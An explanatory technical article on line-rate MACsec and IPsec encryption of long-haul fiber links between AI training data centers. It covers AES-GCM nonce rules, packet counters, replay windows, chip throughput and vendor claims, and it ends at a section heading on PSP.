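# Line-rate encryption of long-haul links between AI data centers

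## What crosses the links between AI data centers, and why is it encrypted?

AI companies train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for neural network arithmetic, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). The accelerators all work on one job and constantly exchange results. When they are in more than one data center, the results travel over optical fiber, which may run for hundreds of kilometers through ducts, manholes and equipment huts that nobody watches around the clock. With line-rate encryption, devices at each end encrypt and decrypt this traffic as fast as the port can send it, so a person who reaches the fiber in between can neither read the data nor change it unnoticed. The methods are older than the AI boom, but training is a demanding use of them because the volumes are very large and a delay in one exchange can hold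 up the whole job.

### Why training outgrew the single site

Electric power and land limit how large a single site can be. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft said it built its second large training site several states away from the first because of the availability of both. Meta found that its planned GPU clusters no longer fit on an existing campus, even counting undeveloped land next door, and now searches outward from each campus until it finds enough sites. In *Networking for Multi-Region Distributed Training*, Omar Baldonado (2025), Meta's director of data center networking, described clusters that draw more power than one data center region can supply.

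Google trained Gemini across multiple sites, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to the reference page *Multicluster training*. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept over 96% of the throughput it measured in a single data center.

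### What the links carry

The usual way to divide a training job between sites is data parallelism. Several groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model, called a replica, and process a different part of the training data, as *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) describes. After each batch of data, a replica has a gradient, which contains one number per parameter for the direction and strength of the change to make to that parameter. Before the next step, the replicas have to add up their gradients using all-reduce, an operation in which every participant contributes a list of numbers and receives the total.

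In the common ring version, $N$ participants form a circle and each cuts its list into $N$ pieces. Each sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After $N-1$ rounds, every participant holds the total for one piece, and another $N-1$ rounds carry the totals to everyone. Each participant therefore sends $2(N-1)/N$ times the size of its list, which is 1 times for two sites and 1.75 times for eight. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has a gradient of 16 terabits, which would take 20 seconds to send over a single link of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

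That is about as long as a training step. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report normal steps of about 20 seconds on Meta's hardware. Their design keeps all the GPUs of one replica in one building because the exchanges within a replica are sensitive to delay. Only the gradient all-reduce crosses between buildings.

Some methods send far less data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, Google, 2026) describes a method that cuts the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, two data centers and one second of computing per step, the method needed 1.7 Gb/s between the sites to keep the accelerators computing 90% of the time, compared with 104 Gb/s for ordinary data parallelism.

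The smaller stream is, if anything, more sensitive, because its fragments are pieces of the model's weights. A gradient describes a change to the weights, so it is of limited use to a thief who doesn't have them. Anyone who read 24 consecutive steps of the smaller stream would collect every fragment, and so have a nearly current copy of the model.

Complete copies of a training job's state also cross the links. A replica that restarts after a failure needs the job's current state. In the system of Douillard and colleagues, it fetches the parameters and the optimizer's running averages from a healthy peer, which may be far away. This transfer is three times the size of the model. Salpekar and colleagues likewise let restarted GPUs load checkpoints, the saved states of a job, directly from other GPUs.

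Two more kinds of traffic may cross the links, depending on how the operator lays out the job. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds different layers of the model, and the links carry the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) demonstrated this between data centers. Training data, which may include licensed or private material, crosses whenever a site works on text or images stored at another.

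### The path of one packet

A packet of gradient data starts in the memory of a GPU, and the network card beside the GPU reads it by remote direct memory access (RDMA). Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* uses this term for one machine reading or writing another's memory without involving the processor or operating system. Operators widely use RoCE, the version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, for training. The receiving card returns acknowledgements to the sender. Over a long route, the acknowledgements come back late and more data is in flight at any moment. *MatchRDMA* (2026) aims to relieve this difficulty.

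The packet goes from the card to the switch in its rack. In the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, it then goes to a switch that joins the racks of one zone, then to one that joins the zones of the building. A packet bound for a distant region passes through one more layer, the inter-site routers. These have deep buffers because a long link needs room for the data that keeps arriving after the receiver has signaled the sender to pause. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) puts the capacity of this layer at 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair of regions.

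A coherent module plugged into the router turns the packet's bits into light of one wavelength. A multiplexer then combines many wavelengths on one pair of fibers. Meta puts 64 wavelengths on each pair, at 800 gigabits per second each, for a total of 51.2 terabits per second. At that rate, carrying 16 petabits per second takes more than 300 fiber pairs and 20,000 wavelengths. Because light fades with distance, Meta's routes longer than about 150 kilometers need amplifier sites along the way. An optical amplifier strengthens the light without decoding it, so it needs no key to carry encrypted traffic. At the far end, the packet goes through the same equipment in reverse order, until the receiving network card writes the data into a GPU's memory.

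The packet leaves guarded premises where the cable crosses the operator's outer wall or fence, and it re-enters them at the corresponding point at the other site. The inter-site link is everything between these two points, including amplifier huts and carriers' buildings. Cable length is a poor guide to exposure, since a two-kilometer cable under a public road is more exposed than a longer one inside a single fence.

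Engineers describe such a path in layers, each of which wraps the data of the layer above it in its own header or framing. The four that matter for encryption are these:

| Layer | What it handles | Where its framing is read | Encryption at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | A continuous stream of bits on one wavelength | Optical equipment at each end of the fiber | Optical-layer encryption |
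| Ethernet | Frames | The device at the other end of the link | MACsec, an IEEE standard |
| IP | Packets | Every router on the route | IPsec, a family of IETF standards |
| Transport | The data of one connection | The network cards at the two ends | PSP, a protocol from Google |

Encryption at one network layer hides the contents of the layers above it but leaves the framing below it readable. Encrypting at a lower layer therefore hides more, including the machines' addresses, but the protection ends at the next device that has to read those addresses. Encryption at a higher layer can protect data all the way from one network card to the other, but it leaves the addresses visible.

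### The cipher and its one strict rule

Most of these systems use the cipher mode AES-GCM, which encrypts data and detects tampering in one pass. Dworkin (2007) specified it for the US standards agency NIST in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. The underlying block cipher, AES, uses a secret key to turn each 128-bit block into another 128-bit block.

The sender supplies a key $K$, a nonce $N$ (usually 96 bits long) and the data. AES-GCM does not run the data itself through AES. It encrypts a series of counter values, each made of the nonce and a running number, and combines the results with the data by exclusive-or (XOR, addition of bits without carrying). For data blocks $P_1, P_2, \dots$ the encrypted blocks are

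$$C_i = P_i \oplus E_K(N \,\|\, i+1),$$

where $E_K$ stands for AES under the key $K$ and $\|$ for joining two strings of bits. The receiver generates the same series and applies XOR again, which restores the data.

A second calculation produces the authentication tag. The sender encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value $H$. It then treats the encrypted blocks, together with any headers $A$ that have to stay readable, as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates that polynomial at $H$. Finally it masks the result with the one counter value it has kept back:

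$$T = E_K(N \,\|\, 1) \oplus \mathrm{GHASH}_H(A, C).$$

The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the packet if its tag differs from the one that arrived.

All of this depends on never using a nonce twice with the same key. If a device reuses one, the two packets share the same series of encrypted counters. An eavesdropper who XORs the packets together cancels out that series and is left with the XOR of the two plaintexts, so anyone who knows or guesses one plaintext can read the other. The damage to the tags is worse. XORing the two tags removes the mask and leaves an equation in which $H$ is the only unknown, and solving it gives a short list of candidates. An attacker who knows $H$ can compute a valid tag for any change to a packet already seen. Flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so an attacker who also knows what a packet contained can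 replace it with anything of the same length. Dworkin rates the uniqueness of nonces as almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

Devices on fast links usually avoid reusing a nonce under the same key by counting. Dworkin suggests a nonce with 32 bits that identify the device and 64 bits that go up by one with each packet. A nonce can still repeat if a device loses power and restarts its counter under the old key, or if two devices have the same key and identifier. Choosing nonces at random removes the need to track counters and identifiers, but the standard then allows only $2^{32}$ packets per key. An 800 Gb/s link carrying 4,000-byte packets sends 25 million packets a second and would reach that limit in under three minutes.

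Users have complained about this for years. One submission in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021) said higher data rates made nonce reuse hard to avoid in some applications. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) acknowledged the limit on random nonces, and its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with 256-bit blocks and 192-bit nonces. The comment period closed in July 2026 with no draft text yet, so equipment on these links must still follow the 2007 rule.

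### Line rate

The counter design also makes AES-GCM fast. No encrypted counter depends on the one before it, so a chip can compute many at once, and if it can predict the nonce, it can start before the data arrives. At 800 Gb/s, a link carries 6.25 billion AES blocks per second. If a chip runs at one billion cycles per second and each of its AES circuits finishes one block per cycle, it needs at least seven circuits working in parallel. In a mode where each block depended on the previous result, the chip could not split a single packet among these circuits. The chip can also compute the polynomial for the tag in parallel parts.

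Line rate is the full speed of a port, and line-rate encryption keeps up with it for any mix of packet sizes. *Data Center Benchmarking Terminology* (Avramov and Rapp, 2017) lists line rate on all ports as a typical feature of a data center switch, so a slower encryptor becomes the route's bottleneck. Packet size matters because every packet needs its own nonce and tag. An 800 Gb/s port can send 25 million large packets a second, or about 1.2 billion of the smallest Ethernet frames.

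Low average traffic doesn't justify a slower encryptor, because training traffic comes in bursts and in a few large flows. Juniper's *Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers* (2025) describes a test where engineers expected the long link to carry about 200 Gb/s on average, but the job could send up to 800 Gb/s in each direction. An encryptor built for the average would delay each burst, and Microsoft explains that in training generally, one slow part leaves the rest of the GPUs idle.

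### The threat

The attacker to plan for has access to the fiber or to a carrier's equipment along the route. This could be an intruder in a manhole, a technician in an amplifier hut, a criminal group inside the carrier's management network or a state that can compel the carrier to cooperate. Copying traffic is easier than altering it. An attacker can copy it by bending the fiber so that some light escapes or by diverting some of the light with a splitter, and the link can keep working in either case. To alter traffic, the attacker has to sit in the path, receive the signal and send on a changed one. On an unencrypted link, copying exposes whatever the link carries, which can include complete copies of the model. Altering traffic lets an outsider choose numbers that RoCE will write directly into the memory of a training cluster.

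Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, integrity and replay protection. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity means that the receiver notices any change to it. AES-GCM provides both, but it does not stop an attacker from recording a valid packet and sending it again later, because the packet's authentication tag will still be correct. Dworkin leaves that problem to the surrounding protocol, which can number the packets and reject repeats.

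The third property is availability, meaning that the link works when the job needs it. Encryption does not protect availability. A digger can still cut the fiber, and an attacker in the path can corrupt a few bits of each packet so that the receiver correctly discards every packet. Operators have to get availability by other means. Meta uses optical switches that move traffic to a protection path, and the training method of Douillard and colleagues continues with the remaining sites when one drops out.

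## How does MACsec encrypt every frame on an Ethernet link?

MACsec protects Ethernet frames between two neighboring devices on a link. On an inter-site link, these are usually the routers at the two ends, although some coherent modules can also run MACsec. The 802.1AE standard, first published in 2006, defines MACsec, and its current edition is IEEE (2018).

When a route has several links, each switch between them decrypts every frame on arrival and encrypts it again before sending it on, as Hauser, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) describe in *P4-MACsec*.

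### The fields of a frame

An ordinary Ethernet frame consists of two addresses, a two-byte code for the kind of contents (the EtherType), the contents themselves and a four-byte error check. MACsec inserts a security tag after the addresses and an authentication tag after the contents:

| Field | Size | Contents | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and source addresses | 12 bytes | Ethernet addresses of the two devices | Authenticated, readable |
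| Security tag | 8 or 16 bytes | Flags, association number, packet number and sometimes the channel identifier | Authenticated, readable |
| Payload | As before | Original EtherType, any VLAN tag, the IP packet | Encrypted and authenticated |
| Authentication tag | 16 bytes | The result of the AES-GCM check | Receiver recomputes it |
| Error check | 4 bytes | Ethernet's ordinary checksum | None; sender recomputes it after encrypting |

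AES-GCM encrypts the payload $P$ but leaves the headers $A$ (the addresses and security tag) readable. The authentication tag $T$ depends on both, so the receiver rejects a frame if anyone has altered an address in transit.

On a link between two routers, the readable addresses belong to the router ports, not to the machines exchanging data. An eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of every frame. According to the history in IEEE's *802.1AE*, a 2023 amendment added MAC Privacy Protection, an option that packs frames into padded ones to hide these patterns.

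The security tag starts with its own EtherType, 88-E5 in hexadecimal, which identifies the frame as MACsec. The next byte holds six bits of flags and the two-bit association number. The length byte after it matters only for payloads under 48 bytes. Ethernet pads very short frames, so the receiver needs the length to find where the payload ends and the authentication tag begins. The packet number takes up the next four bytes. The last eight bytes, for the channel identifier, are optional because each device on a simple point-to-point link can already identify the other.

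MACsec's protection depends on two settings. The first turns on encryption, which is optional. Every conforming device must be able to authenticate frames without encrypting them, and a link in that mode carries gradients in readable form. The second setting determines how the receiver handles frames that have no security tag. In strict mode, it discards them. The looser modes, which IEEE provides so that operators can introduce MACsec in stages, let these frames through and count them. If an operator forgets to switch to strict mode afterwards, an attacker in the path can insert unprotected frames and the router will accept them.

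### Channels, keys and the nonce

The receiver has to know which key to use for each frame. MACsec organizes keys by secure channel, a one-way stream of frames from one sender. A link between two routers has at least one channel in each direction. Each channel has a 64-bit identifier, made of the sender's 48-bit Ethernet address and a 16-bit port number.

A channel stays in place as its keys change. It contains a succession of secure associations, each with its own session key, or SAK, and the association number in the security tag identifies which one the sender used. The devices agree on the keys beforehand through a separate protocol, MKA. If a channel is using association 0, the devices install the next key as association 1 while traffic continues. When the sender starts marking its frames with a 1, the receiver switches to the new key. IEEE requires the sender to make this change within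 the time it takes to send one minimum-size frame, without dropping any frames.

Both directions of a link can use the same SAK, so packet numbers alone would not make a safe nonce. Each router would have a packet number 1, a packet number 2 and so on, and every pair would break the AES-GCM rule against reuse. The original cipher suites therefore put the sender's identity into the 96-bit nonce:

$$N = \text{channel identifier (64 bits)} \,\|\, \text{packet number (32 bits)}.$$

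The channel identifier is part of the nonce even when the sender leaves it out of the frame. The packet number goes up by one with each frame. When it reaches its maximum and no new key is ready, the port stops passing traffic. Stopping is the right choice for security, but it would affect a training job the same way a failed link does.

### How long a packet counter lasts

A 32-bit counter allows about 4.3 billion frames. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes, and Ethernet needs another 20 bytes' worth of time between frames for a gap and a start signal, which makes 116 bytes, or 928 bits. At 800 Gb/s that gives

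$$\frac{800 \times 10^9}{928} \approx 862 \text{ million frames per second}, \qquad \frac{2^{32}}{862 \times 10^6} \approx 5.0 \text{ seconds}.$$

Training traffic mostly uses large packets. A frame with a 4,096-byte payload takes up about 4,200 bytes with all its headers, so the same port sends 24 million a second:

| Frames at 800 Gb/s | Frames per second | 32-bit counter lasts | 64-bit counter lasts |
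|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 862 million | 5 seconds | About 680 years |
| 4 KB payload | 24 million | 3 minutes | Over 24,000 years |

In practice the devices have less time than that. MKA distributes a new key when the counter is three-quarters used, which leaves 1.25 seconds with the smallest frames, and IEEE allows a device up to one second to prepare a key it has received. With 4 KB payloads, the last quarter takes 45 seconds, but Seaman (2011), in *GCM Cipher Suites with Extended Packet Numbering*, pointed out that a router may suspend MKA for about 60 seconds while it upgrades its software. At 800 Gb/s the counter could therefore run out during the upgrade even with large packets.

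(Two published figures for 400 Gb/s don't fit this arithmetic. Seaman has a 32-bit counter running out in a little over two seconds, and the standard equates $2^{30}$ frames with about nine. It takes roughly two and a half seconds to send $2^{30}$ of the smallest frames and ten to send $2^{32}$.)

An IEEE amendment, *802.1AEbw-2013*, solved this problem by adding two cipher suites with 64-bit packet numbers, a feature called extended packet numbering (XPN). Even a 3.2 Tb/s port sending only the smallest frames would take about 170 years to use up these numbers. Juniper's *MACSec* page requires customers to turn on XPN for every interface of 40 Gb/s or more.

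Simply making the packet number longer would not have worked. With a 64-bit identifier in front of it, the nonce would have grown to 128 bits, and NIST's rules for AES-GCM allow only $2^{32}$ packets per key unless the nonce is exactly 96 bits long. Seaman proposed shrinking the identifier instead. Through MKA, each sender gets a 32-bit short identifier that no other user of the same key has, and the nonce becomes

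$$N = \big(\text{short identifier (32 bits)} \,\|\, \text{packet number (64 bits)}\big) \oplus \text{salt (96 bits)}.$$

MKA distributes the salt with the key. Every frame under that key uses the same salt, so it can't make two different nonces collide, but it prevents an outsider from predicting the sequence of nonces.

The frame format also stayed the same, so a frame still carries only the lower 32 bits of the packet number, and the receiver works out the upper 32 from the traffic it has already accepted. It assumes the upper bits are unchanged unless the lower bits have clearly wrapped around. For example, suppose the lowest number it will still accept is 00000007 8234DEF0 in hexadecimal and the next frame carries 2A2B5051. The lower half has gone from large to small, so the receiver takes the full number to be 00000008 2A2B5051. If it guesses wrong, it uses the wrong nonce, the authentication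 check fails, and it discards the frame.

This works as long as the receiver misses no more than $2^{31}$ frames in a row. At 800 Gb/s, sending that many frames takes two and a half seconds if they are the smallest size, or a minute and a half if they are large. A long interruption in which the sender keeps transmitting could therefore leave the receiver with the wrong upper bits. MKA periodically sends the upper bits so the receiver can correct them.

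The XPN suites also don't support an older option that let senders leave the first bytes of the payload unencrypted to accommodate early hardware. A link that uses these suites with encryption turned on therefore encrypts the whole payload.

### The replay window

The packet number also provides the replay protection that AES-GCM lacks. The receiver keeps a lowest acceptable packet number and discards anything below it. After each valid frame, it recalculates this limit as

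$$\text{limit} = \max(\text{old limit},\ \text{next expected number} - \text{window}).$$

With a window of zero, frames must arrive in strict order and no replay succeeds. If the window is 64, a receiver that has just accepted frame 1,000 expects 1,001 next but accepts any frame numbered 937 or higher. Only valid frames can move this lower limit, so an attacker can't make the receiver discard real frames by forging one with a huge packet number.

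The window exists because some networks deliver frames out of order. The receiver does not check for duplicates inside the window, so an attacker can replay those frames. On a busy 800 Gb/s link, a window of 1,000 large frames covers only about 40 microseconds of traffic. But training traffic comes in bursts, and when a burst ends, the window's lower limit stops moving. The last 1,000 frames can then be replayed until more traffic arrives or the key agreement software raises the limit, as IEEE permits it to do.

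A single fiber or wavelength between two routers cannot reorder frames, so the replay window can be zero. Networks that give some frames priority over others can avoid a wide window by using the 2017 amendment, which lets the sender use up to eight channels, one per class of traffic, each with its own counter. Frames within a class stay in order, so the receiver can apply the strict check to each class separately.

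### How chips keep up

The minimum of seven parallel AES circuits for an 800 Gb/s port rises to 25 for a 3.2 Tb/s port at the same clock speed. Real designs need more than the minimum because frames rarely divide evenly into AES blocks. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of Ethernet To 800G And MACsec Encryption*, an article that promotes engines from the chip designer Rambus, explains that the hardware pads an incomplete 16-byte block with zeros. A 49-byte payload therefore takes as many blocks as a 64-byte one. Each frame also needs one more AES operation to mask its authentication tag.

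Short frames cause a different problem at higher speeds. At 3.2 Tb/s, an engine running at a billion clock cycles per second receives 400 bytes per cycle, enough for more than three of the smallest MACsec frames. If the chip's internal data path could carry only one frame per cycle, short frames would leave most of it empty and the engine would fall behind. Designers therefore divide the path into segments, so that the end of one frame, a complete short frame and the start of another can all travel in the same cycle. Rambus uses a segmented bus in its 1.6 and 3.2 Tb/s engine and says it lets the engine process several packets per clock cycle.

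The engine also has to find the right key for each of these frames. On the receiving side, it uses the port, channel identifier and association number to look up the key, packet number and replay limit in a table. The slow steps are expanding the key into the form the AES circuits use and computing the secret value $H$. A chip does both once, when the key arrives, and the standard allows one second for this. Handling the key for each frame then takes only a table lookup, so one set of AES circuits can serve many ports by taking frames from each in turn, along with their keys. The Rambus engine does this for up to 64 ports.

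### What the makers specify

The figures in this table come from the makers themselves:

| Product | What it is | Speed | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho4 (Broadcom) | Router chip | Joins four 800 Gb/s links into one 3.2 Tb/s port | MACsec on every port at full speed |
| Silicon One P200 (Cisco) | Router chip | 51.2 Tb/s in total, ports up to 800 Gb/s | MACsec and IPsec at line rate |
| MACsec-IP-364 (Rambus) | Engine design for use inside other companies' chips | Ports of 1.6 and 3.2 Tb/s | MACsec at line rate, IPsec optional |

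Broadcom (2025) announced Jericho4 for links of more than 100 kilometers that carry RoCE traffic between AI data centers. A report that Broadcom hosts described line-rate encryption as the main new feature of Jericho2c+, an earlier chip in the family. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* reported that Broadcom expected Jericho4 to be in production equipment in the first quarter of 2026.

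The advertised capacity of these chips is about twice what they can encrypt toward the fiber. Broadcom's largest system has 36,000 of the 3.2 Tb/s ports, and The Next Platform counts 4,500 Jericho4 chips in it, or eight ports (25.6 Tb/s) per chip. A P200 in a stand-alone router has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, but if half of them connect to the data center, it also has 25.6 Tb/s left for long-haul links. Meta's lower figure of 16 petabits per second between two regions would require at least 625 such chips at each end.

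A line-rate claim also needs a packet rate. Cisco lists the P200 at over 20 billion packets per second. At 51.2 Tb/s, 20 billion packets per second works out to 320 bytes per packet, including the gap between frames, so the published rate covers full-speed traffic only if frames average about 300 bytes or more. Filling the chip with the smallest MACsec frames would take 55 billion packets per second. In the P200's data sheet, Cisco (2025) claims line rate "at very small packets" without giving a number or naming an encryption protocol. This limit is unlikely to matter for gradients sent in 4 KB packets, which need only about 1.5 billion packets per second at full load, but it would matter for an operator who sent many small requests over the same routers.

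MACsec reduces throughput more when frames are small. Cisco (2022) lists the MACsec throughput of the ASR 1001-X, a much slower router with 10 Gb/s ports, as 98% of line rate with 1,418-byte frames, 93% with a typical internet mix and 66% with 64-byte frames. The bytes MACsec adds to each frame account for nearly all of the loss in the first two cases. With 64-byte frames, they would explain a drop to about 72%, and the rest of the loss is probably due to the router's packet processor, which was 93% busy.

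### Across a carrier's Ethernet service

When an operator has its own fiber or rents a whole wavelength, nothing between the two routers reads Ethernet frames, and MACsec works as described so far. In a carrier's Ethernet service, however, frames travel between the customer's sites through the carrier's switches, which read the addresses and often the VLAN tag, a four-byte label that assigns a frame to one of several virtual networks on the same port. Carriers use this tag to decide where to send the frame.

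MACsec normally encrypts the VLAN tag along with the rest of the payload, so the carrier sees a frame without one. This works if the service connects one port to one other port, but a service that sorts traffic by VLAN can't sort these frames. For such a service, the sender has to put a VLAN tag in front of the security tag, where the carrier can read it. MACsec can't authenticate this outer tag either, because the carrier may legitimately rewrite it and the receiver would then reject the frame.

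IEEE limits the damage by keeping the original tag inside the encrypted payload and adding a second one outside. The receiver discards the outer tag and uses only the inner one, so an attacker who alters the outer tag can misdirect a frame but can't move it into a different virtual network at the far end. The outer tag still reveals each frame's service and priority. The standard describes a two-port encryption box for this job, with unprotected frames on one side and MACsec on the other. Such a box has less software to inspect than a router and can have its own administrators, but it adds one more device to buy and run at each end.

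Failed key agreement is the more common reason a link does not come up at all. MKA sends its messages in frames with a reserved destination address, which ordinary Ethernet switches discard by design. This ensures that two routers can exchange these messages only if no switch between them needs to read the traffic they are about to encrypt. A carrier's service has such switches, so the messages do not get through and no encrypted session starts. The standard provides other reserved addresses that a carrier's switches forward but the customer's own switches still block.

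Cisco tested this in 2022 with Equinix, a company that runs data centers and sells connections between them. The engineers connected a router in Miami to one in Ashburn, Virginia, over a 10 Gb/s service that sorts traffic by VLAN. The service dropped the standard key-agreement frames, so the engineers had to send them to the broadcast address and change their EtherType before the routers could agree on keys. They also left the VLAN tag unencrypted and cut the largest frame the routers would accept from 9,100 to 9,068 bytes, to make room for the 32 bytes that MACsec adds. The session then came up and carried several routed networks over AES-256.

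Equinix's port-to-port service needs none of these changes because it passes every kind of frame except pause frames, which an Ethernet device sends to briefly stop its neighbor from transmitting. Many RoCE networks depend on pause signals to avoid losing packets, so a training job that crossed such a service would need another way to slow the sender.

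## How do IPsec and encryption in the network card work at these speeds?

MACsec protects one link at a time, so every router along a route needs MACsec hardware and handles the traffic in readable form. For example, a router might copy the readable packets to an unprotected port, according to a 2026 white paper for IEEE 802, the committee behind the Ethernet standards. IPsec encrypts one layer higher and leaves the outer IP header readable. Routers along the way read only that header, so packets can cross a carrier's whole network while only the devices at the two ends hold the key.

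The network card in each machine can also encrypt traffic, which extends protection from the edge of the site to the machine. Cards can use IPsec for this, but Google found it needed too much memory at its scale and designed its own protocol, PSP. An industry group has since added a similar security layer to a newer alternative to RoCE.

### The IPsec packet

IPsec encrypts packets in a format with the name Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP). Kent (2005) defined the current version in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*. With AES-GCM, a packet has these parts:

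| Field | Size | Contents | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP header | 20 or 40 bytes | Addresses, and the number 50 to mark the packet as ESP | None |
| Security index (SPI) | 4 bytes | A number by which the receiver finds the key | Authenticated, readable |
| Sequence number | 4 bytes | A count of packets | Authenticated, readable |
| Initialization vector | 8 bytes | The part of the nonce that changes with each packet | Readable; any change makes the check fail |
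| Payload | As before | The original data | Encrypted and authenticated |
| Trailer | 2 bytes plus padding | Padding, its length and the type of payload | Encrypted and authenticated |
| Authentication tag | 16 bytes | The result of the AES-GCM check | Receiver recomputes it |

ESP has two modes. In transport mode, the sender keeps the original IP header and encrypts everything after it. For a RoCE packet, this hides the RDMA instructions and the data but leaves the addresses of the two machines readable. In tunnel mode, the sender encrypts the original packet, including its header, and puts a new IP header in front. When two routers encrypt traffic for the machines behind them, they use tunnel mode, and the new header contains only the routers' addresses.

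The authentication tag does not cover the outer header, because routers change parts of it in transit. An attacker can therefore misdirect a packet but can't alter its contents.

As with MACsec, an operator has to check that encryption is on, because every ESP device must also support authentication without encryption. Even with encryption on, an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of packets. ESP lets the sender hide these patterns with padding and dummy packets, but Kent considers a constant stream of equal-sized packets impractical in many networks because it takes up bandwidth that other traffic could use.

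### Security associations

A security association is a one-way agreement between a sender and a receiver on a key, a cipher and related settings, so two routers that exchange traffic in both directions need two. They usually set these up with IKEv2, IPsec's key exchange protocol. The receiver chooses a 32-bit security index for each association. It looks up each arriving packet's index in a table to find the key and the record of packets it has already accepted.

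The AES-GCM nonce consists of a four-byte salt, which the devices agree on along with the key, and the eight-byte initialization vector in the packet. The sender can keep the nonce unique with a counter, as in MACsec.

A 32-bit IPsec sequence number runs out as quickly as MACsec's original packet number. With replay protection on, the devices have to replace the security association before that happens. Kent's solution is a 64-bit sequence number, with only the lower 32 bits sent in the packet, as in MACsec's extended numbering.

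### What limits IPsec at high speed

A single tunnel is hard to split among several encryption engines. Every packet in a security association needs the next sequence number, and the receiver keeps a single record of the numbers it has accepted. Two engines working on the same association would have to coordinate tens of millions of times a second. Kent similarly advises against sharing an association among several senders, because ESP has no way to synchronize their counters and replay protection stops working. Designers therefore tend to assign each tunnel to one engine, which limits the tunnel to that engine's speed.

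A tunnel's traffic also tends to stay on one path. Routers with several links commonly pick one based on a packet's addresses and port numbers. Tunnel mode encrypts the port numbers and replaces the addresses with those of the tunnel's endpoints, so these routers send all the tunnel's packets over the same link.

Sending a tunnel's packets over several paths at once can make an IPsec receiver discard valid packets because they arrive too late for its replay window. The receiver accepts packets out of order as long as they fall inside this window. Unlike a MACsec receiver, it also records which packets in the window have arrived so that it can reject duplicates. A common window size is 64 packets. At 800 Gb/s with 4 KB packets, 64 packets pass in 2.7 microseconds, during which light travels about 530 meters in fiber. If one path is longer than another by more than that, the receiver will discard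 valid packets from the longer path. To tolerate a difference of one millisecond, or 200 kilometers of fiber, the receiver needs a window of about 24,000 packets, and recording their arrival takes 3 kilobytes per security association.

Operators can avoid all of these limits by running several associations in parallel between the same two sites. Each has its own key, counter and window, so each can have its own engine. If each also has its own outer addresses, the routers can spread the associations over different links while keeping the packets within each one in order. Even 40,000 associations, one in each direction for each of the 20,000 wavelengths between two of Meta's regions, would be few to store across hundreds of router chips.

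Parallel security associations help less with a single large flow, because splitting the flow would put its packets out of order again. Training traffic consists of a few large flows, so each encryption engine has to be at least as fast as the largest of them. It therefore matters that chip designers now build IPsec into the router chip, as Cisco has done in the P200.

### Two old figures about IPsec

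Comparisons of encryption methods often repeat that IPsec can't go faster than about 40 Gb/s. Hauser and colleagues did so in 2019, citing a 2016 Cisco white paper promoting MACsec. *Prevent an Encryption Bottleneck on High Speed Links*, a Cisco blog post by a co-author of the white paper, attributes the limit to the routers of the time, which had to send all encrypted traffic through a separate IPsec engine. In the post's example, a router can forward 200 Gb/s but its engine can encrypt only 35 Gb/s. MACsec was faster because Cisco had built it into the circuits of each port.

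So the 40 Gb/s limit came from those routers, not from IPsec. Cisco (2022) listed speeds of up to 100 Gb/s for IPsec with AES-GCM in slides about its Catalyst 9300X switch. The same switch reached only 15 Gb/s with an older method that pairs AES with a separate check, SHA, probably because that method has to process a packet's blocks one after another. Cisco now advertises line-rate IPsec on the P200, which handles 51.2 Tb/s in total. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* also reports that AES-GCM lets IPsec reach terabit speeds. These are manufacturers' figures for a whole chip or device, so a buyer would still need to ask how fast a single tunnel can run.

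The other figure is that IPsec reduces a link's throughput by 20 to 90%. Pérez-Resa, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues (2018) repeated it in *Chaotic Encryption for 10-Gb Ethernet Optical Links*, which proposes a competing method. They cite a test at the Rochester Institute of Technology, reported by Troell, Burns and colleagues (2005) in *Converged vs. Dedicated IPSec Encryption Testing in Gigabit Ethernet Networks*. The test compared dedicated encryptors made by SafeNet, which had approached the institute about the test, with a Cisco Catalyst 6509 switch that had an add-on IPsec accelerator. The links ran at 1 and 2.5 Gb/s.

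Gemalto's *Securing Your High Speed Ethernet WAN*, a 2016 brochure from the company that had bought SafeNet, gives detailed results from a follow-up test at the same institute, with the same model of switch. IPsec added 57 bytes to each frame. If the percentages are shares of what a gigabit link can carry with those bytes included, they correspond to the packet rates in the last column:

| Frame size | Share of maximum throughput | Packets per second (calculated) |
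|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 27% | 240,000 |
| 128 bytes | 47% | 290,000 |
| 256 bytes | 73% | 270,000 |
| 512 bytes | About 100% | 210,000 |

The packet rate hardly changed between 64-byte and 256-byte frames, so the accelerator evidently couldn't process more than about 300,000 packets per second. With frames of 512 bytes or more, the link filled up before the accelerator reached that limit. The large losses therefore came from the packet-rate limit of one accelerator built for gigabit links. SafeNet was already using the 27% figure to sell its own encryptors in *High speed Ethernet WAN* (2010). The extra bytes still reduce capacity today, but only by a few percent with large packets.

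### How PSP avoids storing keys

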